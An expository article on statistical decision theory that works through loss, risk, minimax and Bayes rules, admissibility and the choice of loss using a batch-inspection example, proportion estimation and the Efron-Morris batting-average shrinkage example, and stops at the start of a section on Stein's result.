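# Loss functions in statistical decisions: scoring actions and comparing estimators under assumed data-generating processes

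## Actions, losses and candidate processes: the parts of a statistical decision

Statistical decision theory evaluates methods of analysing data by the losses that result from the actions they lead to. Someone who estimates a proportion, compares two drugs or forecasts a price eventually acts on the answer, even if only by reporting it, and some wrong answers do more harm than others. The statistician therefore assigns a loss to each way of being wrong and calculates the average loss if the method were used repeatedly on fresh data. That average depends on the process that produces the data. Since nobody knows this process for certain, the statistician calculates the average for each process that might be the true one. The mathematician Abraham Wald gave the theory its general form between 1939 and 1950.

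### A batch to ship or reject

One small problem illustrates most of the definitions. A manufacturer must either ship or reject a batch of parts. Every batch is either good, with 5% of its parts defective, or bad, with 30% defective. The manufacturer can test one part before choosing. Shipping a bad batch costs 10 units of money, and rejecting a good batch costs 2. Shipping a good batch or rejecting a bad one costs nothing.

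The actions are shipping and rejecting, and a stands for either one. The observation y is the test result, a pass or a fail. A data-generating process is a probability distribution over possible observations. The example has two, because the tested item fails with probability 0.05 if the batch is good and 0.30 if it is bad. Each is a model configuration, meaning one candidate process within a statistical model, and the parameter θ identifies it. Here θ is either "good" or "bad". In larger problems it is a number or a long list of numbers.

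The loss function L(a, θ) measures how bad action a is if θ is the true configuration. Here, L(ship, bad) = 10 and L(reject, good) = 2. Multiplying every loss by the same positive constant would not change any decision, so what matters is that the first mistake is five times as bad as the second. Testing cannot determine that ratio, so the manufacturer has to specify it.

A decision rule δ is a function from observations to actions. It specifies in advance what the manufacturer will do if the item passes or fails the test. With two observations and two actions, there are four rules: always ship, always reject, ship only if the item passes, and ship only if it fails. An estimator is a decision rule whose action is an estimate. If the manufacturer wanted to report the share of defective items, the actions would be the numbers from 0 to 1, and the loss might be the squared distance between the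 reported share and the true one. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calls it striking that a decision rule need not involve any conclusion about θ. For example, "always reject" is formally a decision rule, although it ignores the test result.

### The true loss and the loss within the model

Betancourt (2018), in *Calibrating Model-Based Inferences and Decisions*, distinguishes the loss function L(a, θ) from a true loss function L*(a), which does not depend on θ. If a manufacturer ships a batch of parts, the true loss is the actual cost of the refunds, repairs and lost customers that follow. Someone with perfect knowledge of the batch could write down L*(ship) and L*(reject) and choose the action with the smaller loss. To work out how a decision rule performs on average, that person would also need to know the true data-generating process, because it determines how often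 each observation occurs. The manufacturer has neither kind of knowledge when it must decide, so it uses a model that lists candidate processes, with a loss for each action under each process.

If the true process is on the list, and the losses are right, the expected losses that the manufacturer computes from the model are the actual ones. If the true process is merely close to something on the list, they are approximations. Consider a batch with 15% defective items. Under "ship if the item passes" the manufacturer ships such a batch 85% of the time, so the true expected loss is

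0.85 L*(ship) + 0.15 L*(reject).

The two-kinds model gives neither these probabilities nor the loss from shipping a batch of this middling quality. The model is misspecified, meaning that the true data-generating process lies outside the model space, the set of processes that the model allows. Betancourt warns that it is difficult to say how inaccurate the computed losses become as the approximation gets worse.

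The state space contains the processes that the decision-maker believes possible, and it may differ from the model space. A manufacturer might think that a batch can hold any share of defectives between 0 and 40% but still reason with two kinds of batch because the arithmetic is easier. For Manski, the relevant test of a rule is then its performance over the whole state space, even if the rule came from a much smaller model. The batch example assumes, for convenience, that the two sets coincide.

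### What Wald did

Before Wald, statisticians had separate theories of estimation and hypothesis testing, although the batch problem seems to call for a single theory. R. A. Fisher, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, all working in England, had studied how to form good estimates of unknown quantities and construct good tests of hypotheses. Others must have seen that both are ways of making decisions under uncertainty, but Wald was the first to treat them formally as such, according to the *Abraham Wald* entry in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences (2008). He had trained as a geometer in Vienna and reached the United States as a refugee in 1938. He published his article on estimation and hypothesis testing in 1939. According to Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, the article already contained all the main concepts of the later theory, including loss, risk and the minimax solution,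 though not always under these names.

Expected loss scores a rule in the same way in estimation, where the actions are the values one might report, and in testing, where they are "accept" and "reject". Wald called the loss the weight function. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) interprets its value as the loss suffered when a given distribution is the true one and the statistician makes a given decision. He also considers weights that are 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one. Expected loss is then the probability of error, so the older way of judging tests by their error rates is a special case. Wald brought the work together in a 1950 book of the same title.

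Wald knew problems like this batch from practice, because he designed sampling plans for quality inspection at Columbia University during the war. In the kind of plan that Schneeweiss describes, the inspector picks a share of defectives at or below which a lot counts as good and a higher share at or above which it counts as bad. The plan must accept good lots with probability at least 1 − α and bad lots with probability at most β. The rule "ship if the item passes" has an α of 0.05 and a β of 0.70, so an inspector who insists on a β of 0.10 would reject it. Whether that is wise depends on the loss from each mistake and on how often bad batches occur, which α and β do not measure.

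### Scoring the four rules

The risk of a decision rule is its expected loss over repeated data from one fixed configuration. If p(y | θ) is the probability of observation y under configuration θ, then

R(δ, θ) = Σ_y p(y | θ) L(δ(y), θ).

With continuous observations, an integral replaces the sum. Under the rule "ship if the item passes", the manufacturer rejects a good batch if the item fails, which happens 5% of the time. The loss is then 2, so the risk is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. With a bad batch, the item passes 70% of the time and the manufacturer ships, for a loss of 10, so the risk is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The first two columns of figures below show the risks for each rule, calculated the same way. Each of the last two columns reduces a rule's pair of risks to a single number.

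| Decision rule | Risk if the batch is good | Risk if the batch is bad | Maximum risk | Average risk if 10% of batches are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ship | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Always reject | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.80 |
| Ship if the item passes | 0.1 | 7 | 7 | 0.79 |
| Ship if the item fails | 1.9 | 3 | 3 | 2.01 |

No rule has the lowest risk in both of the first two columns, as is usual, but one can at least try to discard rules that are plainly worse than another. One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is somewhere lower, and a rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. None of the four rules dominates another. Even "ship if the item fails" survives the comparison with "always reject", because its risk for a good batch is 1.9 rather than 2. It becomes inadmissible once the manufacturer may randomise, that is, let a chance device pick the rule. Following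 "always reject" with probability 0.9 and "ship if the item passes" otherwise gives a risk of 1.81 for a good batch and 0.7 for a bad one, against 1.9 and 3 for "ship if the item fails". Manski observes that the advice to avoid dominated choices is almost universally accepted, but that there is no clearly best way to choose among the rest.

One way is to average. The decision-maker puts prior weights π(θ) on the configurations, adding up to 1, and computes the Bayes risk

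r(π, δ) = Σ_θ π(θ) R(δ, θ).

If one batch in ten is bad, "ship if the item passes" has a Bayes risk of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 7 = 0.79, the lowest of the four, but this ranking depends on the prior. When fewer than about 3% of batches are bad, shipping everything is better, because a failed item is then too likely to have come from a good batch to justify risking the loss of 2 from rejecting one. Above about 21%, rejecting everything is best, because 2(1 − p) falls below 0.1(1 − p) + 7p once the share p of bad batches passes 1.9/8.9. The test affects the decision only between these two points. "Ship if the item fails" is not the best rule under any prior.

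The other way is to guard against the worst case. The maximum risk of a rule is its largest risk over all configurations, max_θ R(δ, θ), and a minimax rule minimises this maximum. Without randomising, the minimax rule is "always reject", with a maximum risk of 2. If the manufacturer may randomise, the minimax rule is to reject after a fail and ship with probability 0.225 after a pass, which has a risk of about 1.57 for good and bad batches alike. Under a prior with about 21% of batches bad, "always reject" and "ship if the item passes" have the same average risk, also about 1.57, and no rule has a lower one. This is an instance of Wald's general result, reported by Schneeweiss, that under suitable conditions a minimax rule also minimises Bayes risk for the least favourable prior, the one that makes the lowest attainable average risk as high as possible. Wald thought of the problem as a game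 against Nature, who picks θ. He recommended the minimax rule when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it.

"Always reject" ignores the test completely, which seems odd even for a cautious manufacturer, but testing one item provides little evidence. With five items and the rule "ship only if all five pass", the risks are about 0.45 and 1.68, so the maximum falls below 2 and the minimax rule uses the test results. In some problems, though, more evidence does not help the minimax rule. Suppose that a bad batch adds 3 to the loss whatever the manufacturer does, say for the wasted material. Every rule now has a risk of at least 3 for a bad batch. "Always reject" has a risk of exactly 3, and any rule that sometimes ships a bad batch has a higher one, so "always reject" remains minimax even if the manufacturer tests a thousand items. The statistician Leonard Savage made this complaint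 in 1951, calling the criterion "ultrapessimistic".

Regret removes the difficulty. The regret of an action is its loss minus the loss of the best action for the same configuration,

L(a, θ) − min_d L(d, θ),

where d runs over all the actions, and the regret of a rule is its risk minus that same smallest loss. The extra 3 cancels, because the manufacturer would have paid it anyway. What remains is the table above, where the best action costs 0 for each kind of batch and regret equals risk. Minimising the maximum regret therefore leads back to rules that use the data. With two actions the regret of a rule is also easy to read: it is the probability of the wrong action times the size of the loss when that happens, as in 0.70 × 10 = 7. Manski prefers maximum regret for reasons of this kind, and because it measures what ignorance of θ costs. Minimax regret has a known oddity of its own. Withdrawing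 an action that nobody would have chosen can change which of the remaining ones the criterion selects. The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a serious objection in 1954; Manski replies that it does no harm to welfare, since the selected rule, when it is unique, is never a dominated one.

### Deciding before the data and deciding after

Risk and Bayes risk are averages over test results that might occur. A manufacturer who is holding a failed item may wonder why the passes that did not happen should matter. The natural alternative is to start from the observation. Bayes' theorem turns the prior into posterior weights,

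π(θ | y) = p(y | θ) π(θ) / p(y), with p(y) = Σ_θ p(y | θ) π(θ),

and the posterior expected loss of an action is its loss averaged with these weights:

ρ(a, y) = Σ_θ π(θ | y) L(a, θ).

If one batch in ten is bad, a batch passes with probability 0.925, and a batch that passes is bad with probability 0.07/0.925, or 7.6%. The posterior expected loss is then 0.76 for shipping and 1.85 for rejecting. A batch that fails is bad with probability 40%, and the posterior expected loss is 4 for shipping and 1.2 for rejecting. So the manufacturer ships after a pass and rejects after a fail, which is the rule with the lowest Bayes risk in the table.

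The agreement is no accident. Write the Bayes risk out in full and change the order of the sums, using p(y | θ) π(θ) = p(y) π(θ | y):

r(π, δ) = Σ_θ π(θ) Σ_y p(y | θ) L(δ(y), θ)
= Σ_y p(y) Σ_θ π(θ | y) L(δ(y), θ)
= Σ_y p(y) ρ(δ(y), y).

Each observation y contributes one term to the last sum, and the rule affects that term only through the action it prescribes for y. Choosing the action with the smallest posterior expected loss for each y therefore minimizes every term, and so minimizes the sum. In the example, the two terms are 0.925 × 0.757 = 0.70 and 0.075 × 1.2 = 0.09, which add up to 0.79.

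The argument holds only if the action can be chosen separately for each observation. Suppose company policy forbids acting on a single test, so only "always ship" and "always reject" remain. "Always ship" then has the lower Bayes risk, 1.00 against 1.80, but after an item fails, rejecting still has the lower posterior expected loss. Manski cites research on treatment choice in which the two criteria can also lead to different choices when the permitted rules are restricted.

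Some Bayesians go beyond the mathematical equivalence and argue that averaging over data one has not seen is wrong in principle. James Berger's 1985 textbook calls the wish to minimise Bayes risk "rather bizarre" from this point of view. Manski replies that many people cannot state a prior they believe in, so the equivalence does not help them, and that somebody has to decide which data to collect before there are any to condition on. The batch example illustrates the second reply. Without a test, the manufacturer ships everything, at an average loss of 1.00. With the test, the average loss is 0.79, so testing an item is worth up to 0.21 per batch. The manufacturer must decide whether to pay for the test before it has a result from which to compute a posterior.

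### Two meanings of sensitivity and two of calibration

Both words come up constantly in discussions of statistical decisions, and each has two uses that have little to do with one another.

Sensitivity to the data is how much results and losses vary over the observations that might have been made. Betancourt uses the term in this sense and looks at the whole distribution of losses before averaging it. Under "ship if the item passes", with one bad batch in ten, the manufacturer loses 10 on 7% of batches, 2 on 4.5% and nothing on the rest. The mean loss is 0.79, although no single batch loses that amount. A firm that could not survive many losses of 10 might require a loss of at most 2 on at least 95% of batches. That would exclude "ship if the item passes", even though it has the lowest mean loss. Of the two rules that meet the requirement, "always reject" has the lower mean loss.

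Sensitivity to assumptions is how much a decision or its expected loss changes when the prior, the model or the loss function changes. If a quarter of batches are bad rather than a tenth, the best rule is "always reject", with a Bayes risk of 1.50 against 1.83 for "ship if the item passes". If a tenth of batches are bad but both mistakes have a loss of 1, as in Wald's simplified weights, the best rule is "always ship", with a Bayes risk of 0.10 against 0.115. Changing the model matters less here. If bad batches contain 20% defectives rather than the 30% the manufacturer assumed, and the original losses apply, the best rule stays the same and its Bayes risk rises from 0.79 to 0.89. These comparisons show which assumptions the decision depends on, but not how to choose when different assumptions favor different actions, a limitation that Manski stresses.

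Calibrating a decision rule means computing its expected loss over the configurations of a model before relying on the rule. Betancourt describes a frequentist version, which takes the maximum risk, and a Bayesian version, which averages the risk over the prior. For the rule "ship if the item passes", the maximum is 7 and the average is 0.79. In larger models, these numbers usually have to come from simulated data. They hold only for the model and rule used to compute them, so a manufacturer who changes the rule after looking at the results has to recompute them.

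Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match the frequencies of what then happens. The manufacturer who states a 7.6% chance of a bad batch after a pass and 40% after a fail is calibrated if those are the actual shares of bad batches in the two groups. If a quarter of all batches were bad, the shares would be about 20% and 67%, so the forecasts would be wrong and the average loss would be 1.83 instead of the predicted 0.79. Calibration alone does not ensure good decisions. Someone who never tests and states 10% for every batch is perfectly calibrated if one batch in ten is bad, but acting on that forecast means shipping everything, at an average loss of 1.00.

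## Estimating a proportion: how the loss function decides which estimator is best

Suppose the manufacturer wants to report the share p of a large batch that is defective, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. An inspector tests n parts at random and finds X defective. If the batch is much larger than the sample, the tests are practically independent and X has a binomial distribution. Each value of p is a model configuration. Most people would report the sample proportion X/n without thinking about losses. Whether another estimator does better depends on the loss assigned to each error and on which values of p matter.

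The usual loss is squared error, L(a, p) = (a − p)². The risk of an estimator is then its variance plus the square of its bias, where the bias is the difference between its average over repeated samples and p. Since X has mean np and variance np(1 − p), the sample proportion has no bias, and its risk is

R(X/n, p) = np(1 − p)/n² = p(1 − p)/n.

The risk is zero if no parts or all parts are defective, because every sample then gives the right answer. It is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/(4n). With 25 tests, the largest risk is 0.0100, or a typical error of 0.1.

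### An estimator with the same risk everywhere

An estimator that pulls the sample proportion towards 1/2 has a lower risk in the middle of the range but some bias near the ends. One way to do this is to add c imaginary defective parts and d imaginary sound ones to the sample and report (X + c)/(n + c + d). This is also the posterior mean if the prior for p is Beta(c, d), whose density is proportional to p^(c−1) (1 − p)^(d−1). The posterior mean is the Bayes rule under squared error, as explained below.

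The bias of this estimator is [c − (c + d)p]/(n + c + d), so its risk is

[np(1 − p) + (c − (c + d)p)²] / (n + c + d)².

Collecting powers of p turns the numerator into

[(c + d)² − n] p² + [n − 2c(c + d)] p + c².

Both brackets vanish if c + d = √n and c = √n/2, so the risk no longer depends on p. The estimator is then (X + √n/2)/(n + √n), and its risk is (n/4)/(n + √n)² = 1/(4(1 + √n)²). It is usually named after the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann, who worked out minimax estimates under squared error for several specific problems in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation* (1950). With 25 tests, the inspector adds 2.5 defective and 2.5 sound parts and reports (X + 2.5)/30, with a risk of 1/144, or about 0.0069.

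No estimator has a smaller maximum risk than the Hodges-Lehmann estimator. The proof, given in general form in Hoff's *Minimax estimation* (2013), uses the facts that the estimator is a Bayes rule for some prior π and that its risk is a constant r. Any other estimator δ has a maximum risk at least as large as its average risk under π, because a maximum is never below an average. That average risk is at least r, because the Bayes rule has the lowest average risk under π. So the maximum risk of δ is at least r, the maximum risk of the Hodges-Lehmann estimator. The prior here is Beta(√n/2, √n/2), which is least favourable in the sense of the previous section. Other priors with the same first n + 1 moments are also least favourable, because the Bayes estimate depends on the prior only through those moments.

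### What the worst-case guarantee costs

The table gives risks for 25 tests. The third estimator is the Bayes rule for a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which adds one defective and one sound part to the observed counts.

| Estimator | p = 0.05 | p = 0.10 | p = 0.30 | p = 0.50 | Maximum | Average over uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X/25 | 0.0019 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0067 |
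| (X + 2.5)/30 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 | 0.0069 |
| (X + 1)/27 | 0.0027 | 0.0040 | 0.0074 | 0.0086 | 0.0086 | 0.0062 |

Neither the sample proportion nor the minimax rule dominates the other (UNC lecture slides, *Decision Theory 1*, 2025). The minimax rule has the lower risk when p lies within √(1 + 2√n)/(2(1 + √n)) of 1/2. For 25 tests, this range is about 0.22 to 0.78. For a manufacturer whose batches usually have 5% defectives, the minimax rule would have more than three times the risk of the sample proportion. If the inspector found no defective parts in the 25 tests, the minimax estimate would be 8.3% defective.

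The minimax rule compares less favorably with the sample proportion as the number of tests grows. With 10,000 tests, it has the lower risk only for p between about 0.43 and 0.57. At p = 1/2 it lowers the risk by just 2%, from 0.0000250 to 0.0000245, while at p = 0.05 its risk is five times that of the sample proportion. The minimax criterion compares only maximum risks, so it favors this rule for a tiny reduction in the middle of the range despite a large relative increase over most of the rest. Using regret instead of loss doesn't change the result, because reporting p exactly has zero loss and regret therefore equals loss.

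The prior behind the rule is also odd because it depends on how many parts the inspector is going to test, which should not affect anyone's opinion about a batch. For 25 tests, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.20. For 10,000 tests, it is Beta(50, 50), which puts about 95% of the probability between 0.40 and 0.60. Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, rejects minimising the maximum loss because, in his view, it assumes that all values of the unknown quantity are equally likely. That objection does not quite apply to maximum risk here, because the minimax rule matches a prior concentrated around 1/2, whereas equal weights lead to (X + 1)/27 for 25 tests.

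Minimax estimates can also be inconsistent with each other, because the minimax estimate of a difference need not equal the difference of the minimax estimates. Suppose two factories each test 25 parts and the manufacturer wants to estimate the difference between their defect rates. Subtracting one Hodges-Lehmann estimate from the other multiplies the observed difference by 0.83, but Hoff shows that the minimax estimate of the difference multiplies it by √(2n)/(√(2n) + 1), which is 0.88. With independent priors for the two factories, the posterior mean of the difference does equal the difference of the posterior means.

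The rule still has some advantages. The bound of 0.0069 holds whatever p is, so someone with no basis for a prior can rely on it. The rule also applies beyond yes-or-no tests. If the inspector records the damaged fraction of each part's surface, a number between 0 and 1, the same formula gives the minimax estimate of the average fraction, because no distribution on that scale has a larger variance than the yes-or-no one with the same average. The fivefold increase at 10,000 tests is an increase in a very small expected squared error, and the two estimates never differ by more than 0.005 at that sample size. Anyone who considers that difference serious when p is 0.05 but unimportant when p is 0.5 is objecting to squared error as much as to the minimax criterion.

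*The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1952) proposes a compromise. It limits how far the maximum risk may exceed the minimax value, then minimises the average risk under a guessed prior among the rules that respect the limit. The limit restricts the harm a badly wrong prior can do. With 25 tests, a uniform prior and a limit 25% above the minimax value, the method gives (X + 1)/27, whose maximum risk is 23% above the minimax value. The sample proportion exceeds the limit. So does (X + 1)/45, the Bayes rule for a manufacturer who expects 5% defectives and uses the prior Beta(1, 19). Its risk reaches 0.18 if the whole batch is defective.

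### Weighting errors by where they occur

Suppose an error of a given size matters more when p is near 0 or 1. A report of 10% when the truth is 5% may lead the manufacturer to order twice as many spare parts as it needs, while a report of 55% when the truth is 50% changes the order by a tenth. One loss of this kind is

L(a, p) = (a − p)²/(p(1 − p)), for 0 < p < 1.

An error of 0.05 has a loss of 0.01 at p = 0.5 and about 0.053 at p = 0.05. The new risk of any estimator is its old risk divided by p(1 − p). For the sample proportion this gives

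[p(1 − p)/n] / [p(1 − p)] = 1/n,

so the sample proportion now has constant risk. To show that it is minimax, it remains to find a prior for which it is a Bayes rule, and the uniform prior will do. After X defectives in n tests, the posterior density is proportional to p^X (1 − p)^(n−X). Minimising the weighted loss under this density is the same as minimising ordinary squared error under p^(X−1) (1 − p)^(n−X−1). For X between 1 and n − 1 that is a Beta(X, n − X) density, with mean X/n. If X = 0, any report other than 0 has an infinite expected loss, and if X = n the same is true of any report other than 1. The sample proportion is therefore the Bayes rule, and the argument used for the Hodges-Lehmann estimator applies to it without change.

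The Hodges-Lehmann estimator has a risk of 1/(4(1 + √n)² p(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. Only the weight on errors has changed, while the data, model and criterion are the same as before.

Cressie generalizes the middle step of this proof by showing that multiplying the loss by a positive weight w(p) has the same effect on the Bayes rule as multiplying the prior by w(p) instead. A manufacturer who cares more about errors at low p may therefore report the same number from the same data as one who believes more strongly that p is low, and an outsider who sees only their reports cannot tell which is which.

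### What to report from a posterior

The loss function also determines how to reduce a posterior distribution to a single estimate. Suppose the inspector starts with a uniform prior and finds 2 defective parts among 25. The posterior is Beta(3, 24), which is skewed, with a long tail towards higher defect rates, so its mean, median and mode differ.

Under squared error, let m be the posterior mean. The posterior expected loss of reporting a is

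E[(a − p)² | X] = (a − m)² + Var(p | X).

The report affects only the first term, and a = m makes that term zero. The manufacturer should report the mean, 3/27 or 0.111.

Now let the loss be proportional to the size of the error, with a loss of u for each unit by which the report is too low and v for each unit by which it is too high. Consider raising the report a by a tiny amount ε. If p lies below a, the loss rises by vε, and if p lies above a, it falls by uε. Raising the report is worthwhile as long as u P(p > a) exceeds v P(p < a). The two sides balance where

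P(p < a | X) = u/(u + v).

If errors in both directions are equally bad, so that the loss is the absolute error, the best report is the median; otherwise it is some other quantile. In the shipping problem, shipping a bad batch was five times as bad as rejecting a good one. If underestimating the defect rate is likewise five times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount, the best report is the 5/6 quantile.

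| Loss | Best report | Value for 2 defectives in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 0.111 |
| Absolute error | Median | 0.102 |
| Underestimates five times as costly | 5/6 quantile | 0.167 |
| Overestimates five times as costly | 1/6 quantile | 0.055 |
| Same loss for any miss beyond a tiny margin | Mode | 0.080 |

The highest figure is three times the lowest, although all five come from the same posterior. To interpret "16.7% defective", a reader needs to know which loss function produced it.

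Cressie applies the quantile rule to flood forecasts, where a forecast that is too low can leave people in the path of the water. After the floods in eastern Australia in early 2022, the head of the country's insurance council said that 3% of the money spent on such disasters typically goes on prevention and planning and 97% on cleaning up. Cressie suggests that one might predict a river's peak height by the 0.97 quantile of its posterior distribution. This calibration is rough, because the split in spending need not match the relative harm of a forecast that is a metre too low and one that is a metre too high. But it at least ties the loss to something outside the statistics, which the default choice of squared error rarely does.

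Applying a function to the best estimate of p does not always give the best estimate of that function of p. Suppose a machine fails if two parts from the batch are both defective, which happens with probability p². The square of the posterior mean of p is 0.0123, but the best estimate of p² under squared error is the posterior mean of p², which is 0.0159. Quantiles can be transformed directly when the new quantity increases with the old one, so the median of p² is the square of the median of p.

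### Admissible rules and the complete class theorem

Each of the several estimators in the proportion example is best by some standard. Wald wanted to know which rules could be best by at least one standard, and admissibility is a minimal test. A class of rules is complete if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it. Wald's complete class theorems connect admissibility with priors.

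The simplest version of the result linking admissible rules to Bayes rules takes the actions, loss and model as given, allows randomised rules, and assumes finitely many configurations. Duanmu and Roy (2016) note in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that, in this case, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior, and every Bayes rule for a prior that gives positive weight to all configurations is admissible.

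Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, proves this with a picture for two configurations, which also works for the shipping problem. Each rule is a point, with its risk for a good batch on the horizontal axis and its risk for a bad batch on the vertical axis. Randomising between rules fills in the area between the points. The admissible rules lie on the lower left edge, which runs from "always ship" at (0, 10) through "ship if the item passes" at (0.1, 7) to "always reject" at (2, 0). For a given prior, points with the same Bayes risk form a straight line, and a lower line means a lower Bayes risk. The Bayes rule is therefore the point where a line raised from below first touches the area. Changing the prior tilts the line, and as the share of bad batches rises, the point of contact moves along the edge from "always ship" to "always reject". "Ship if the item fails", at (1.9, 3),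 is the upper right corner of the area, so a rising line always reaches some other rule first.

A Bayes rule can be inadmissible if the prior gives no weight to some values of p. For example, if the prior puts all its weight on p = 0, then any estimator that equals 0 when X = 0 has a Bayes risk of zero. This includes an estimator that gives a random number between 0 and 1 whenever X is positive. That estimator is inadmissible because giving 0.5 in those cases instead lowers the risk for every p above 0. Hodges and Lehmann showed in their 1950 paper that randomised estimates are never needed when the loss is a convex function of the estimate, as squared error is.

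With infinitely many configurations, the theorem requires further conditions. Estimating a proportion under squared error meets them, because the range from 0 to 1 is closed and bounded and the risk of every estimator varies continuously with p. Duanmu and Roy show that under these conditions every admissible rule is still a Bayes rule. The conditions fail for the mean of a normal distribution, which can be any number. The sample mean is admissible there, but it is a limit of Bayes rules for wider and wider priors, not the Bayes rule for any prior. (With three or more means to estimate at once, the sample means are not admissible.) In *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) restore the link between admissible and Bayes rules in general by letting priors give infinitely small but positive weight to each configuration.

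These results give little guidance on which prior to use, though people sometimes take them as an argument that everyone should be a Bayesian. For example, the sample proportion is the only Bayes rule for the weighted loss under a uniform prior, so it is admissible for that loss. It is also admissible under squared error, because dividing every risk by p(1 − p) does not change which rules dominate which. By the theorem, it must then be a Bayes rule for squared error too, and it is one for a prior that puts half its weight on p = 0 and half on p = 1. Under that prior a sample is either entirely sound or entirely defective, so any estimator that reports 0 in the first case and 1 in the second has a Bayes risk of zero. Nobody holds this prior, and it has no bearing on what to report after 2 defectives in 25.

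An admissible rule isn't necessarily sensible, either. An inspector who reports 0.3 for every batch without looking at the tests has risk (0.3 − p)², which is zero at p = 0.3. A rule that dominated this one would also need zero risk there. Every value of X from 0 to 25 has positive probability when p = 0.3, so the other rule would have to report 0.3 for every X, which would make it the same rule. The constant guess is therefore admissible, even though its risk is 0.49 if every part is defective. The UNC slides make the same point about guessing 3 for a normal mean. Hoff notes that a weighted average of the sample proportion and any fixed guess strictly between 0 and 1 is also admissible under squared error, however much weight the guess gets, and concludes that admissibility alone cannot identify a procedure.

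Conversely, an inadmissible rule can still be useful. An inspector who loses one of the 25 test results and uses the proportion among the other 24 has a risk of p(1 − p)/24, and the full sample proportion dominates that rule. Yet this inspector has a lower risk than one who always reports 0.3, unless p lies between about 0.22 and 0.40. Rougier warns that an admissible rule does not necessarily dominate an inadmissible one. Someone who finds out that a rule is inadmissible still has to find a rule that beats it. If the problem meets the theorem's conditions, a statistician can avoid choosing a dominated rule in the first place by starting from a prior with positive weight everywhere.

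### Checking the choice of loss

Admissibility and the choice of a minimax rule both take the loss function as given, and the examples above show that the best estimator depends on it. Statisticians regularly check whether a probability model fits the data, but Cressie observes that they have done very little research on how to diagnose or validate a choice of loss. He asks that people at least evaluate their decisions routinely afterwards.

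Rougier gives an example of a loss that looks wrong for its purpose. Netflix's prize competition used squared error to score predictions of how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give a film. As Rougier describes the business, though, the company would recommend only films for which it predicted five stars. The harmful error is then to predict five stars for a film that the customer dislikes, while it hardly matters whether the prediction for a film that won't be recommended is two stars or three. Squared error penalizes a one-star miss equally anywhere on the scale, so a lower score in the competition did not necessarily mean better recommendations. Rougier suspects that the competition was mainly marketing.

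Cressie suggests measuring the harm from using the wrong loss function by computing a decision's expected loss under the true loss function when the decision was chosen using a different, "working" one. Suppose that, for the inspector with 2 defectives in 25, the true loss is 5 per unit of underestimation and 1 per unit of overestimation. Reporting the 5/6 posterior quantile, 0.167, gives the minimum posterior expected loss, 0.101. Reporting the posterior mean, because squared error is customary, gives 0.141, which is 40% more. Reporting the sample proportion, 0.080, gives 0.211, more than twice the minimum.

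The calculation requires a candidate for the true loss, which might come from the manufacturer's records of what past errors cost, if it has kept them. Agreement between two analysts' reports is no evidence that either has the right loss, because, as Cressie notes, quite different loss functions can lead to the same optimal report. Here the sample proportion is the best report under the weighted squared error and also under a loss that treats every miss beyond a tiny margin alike, so we can't tell from a report of 0.080 whether the inspector had either loss in mind.

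## Predicting batting averages: adding up losses over many estimates

No rule dominates the sample proportion when an inspector estimates one defect rate under squared error. But when someone estimates three or more normal means at once and adds up the squared errors, there is an estimator with lower total risk than the separate sample means, whatever the true values are. The best-known example comes from baseball.

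A player's batting average is the number of hits divided by the number of times at bat. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) uses the averages of 18 major league players after 45 at-bats each, early in the 1970 season, to predict their averages for the rest of the season. If a player has the same chance of a hit at every at-bat, independently of earlier results, the early average is a sample proportion with n = 45. The obvious prediction is that the player will keep hitting at the same rate.

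Efron and Morris wanted one unusually good hitter in the sample, because they expected an extreme case to be unfavourable to their method. They picked Roberto Clemente, who had batted 45 times by 26 April. The other 17 were all the players whom the New York Times listed with 45 times at bat that day or a week later. The 18 players each batted between 70 and 586 more times, and their averages over those later attempts serve as the true values.

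The variance of a sample proportion, p(1 − p)/n, depends on p and so differs between players, whereas the theory assumes a common, known variance. Efron and Morris therefore converted each early average Y_i to

X_i = √45 arcsin(2Y_i − 1),

which has a variance close to 1 for any realistic hitter. Clemente's .400 became −1.35, and the mean X̄ of all 18 values was −3.275. They then moved each player 79.1% of the way towards the mean,

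estimate_i = X̄ + 0.209 (X_i − X̄),

and converted the results back to batting averages. The table gives seven of the players.

| Player | First 45 times at bat | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Santo | .244 | .259 | .269 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
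| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

On the transformed scale, the squared errors total 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken estimates. The shrunken estimate is closer for 15 of the 18 players. In 1972 the statistician John Tukey had said such methods would save no more than ten percent in practice. A later textbook chapter by Efron, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, shrinks the averages without transforming them first, giving totals of about 0.076 for the raw averages and 0.021 for the shrunken estimates, in squared batting-average units.

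These totals also include luck in the rest of the season, which no method could have predicted. On the transformed scale, this luck adds about 45/N for a player with N further times at bat, or about 3.0 for all 18 players together. Without it, the total loss for the raw averages would be about seven times that for the shrunken ones, rather than 3.5 times. Most of the improvement comes from giving the early averages little weight. Predicting the group mean for everyone gives a total of about 5.7, so keeping 21% of each player's deviation from that mean reduces the loss only slightly.

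### Stein's result and the James-Stein estimator

Suppose there are k unknown means θ_1, …, θ_k and one observation X_i of each. The observations are independent and normal, with variance 1. The loss is the sum of the squared errors,

L(a, θ) = Σ_i (a_i − θ_i)².

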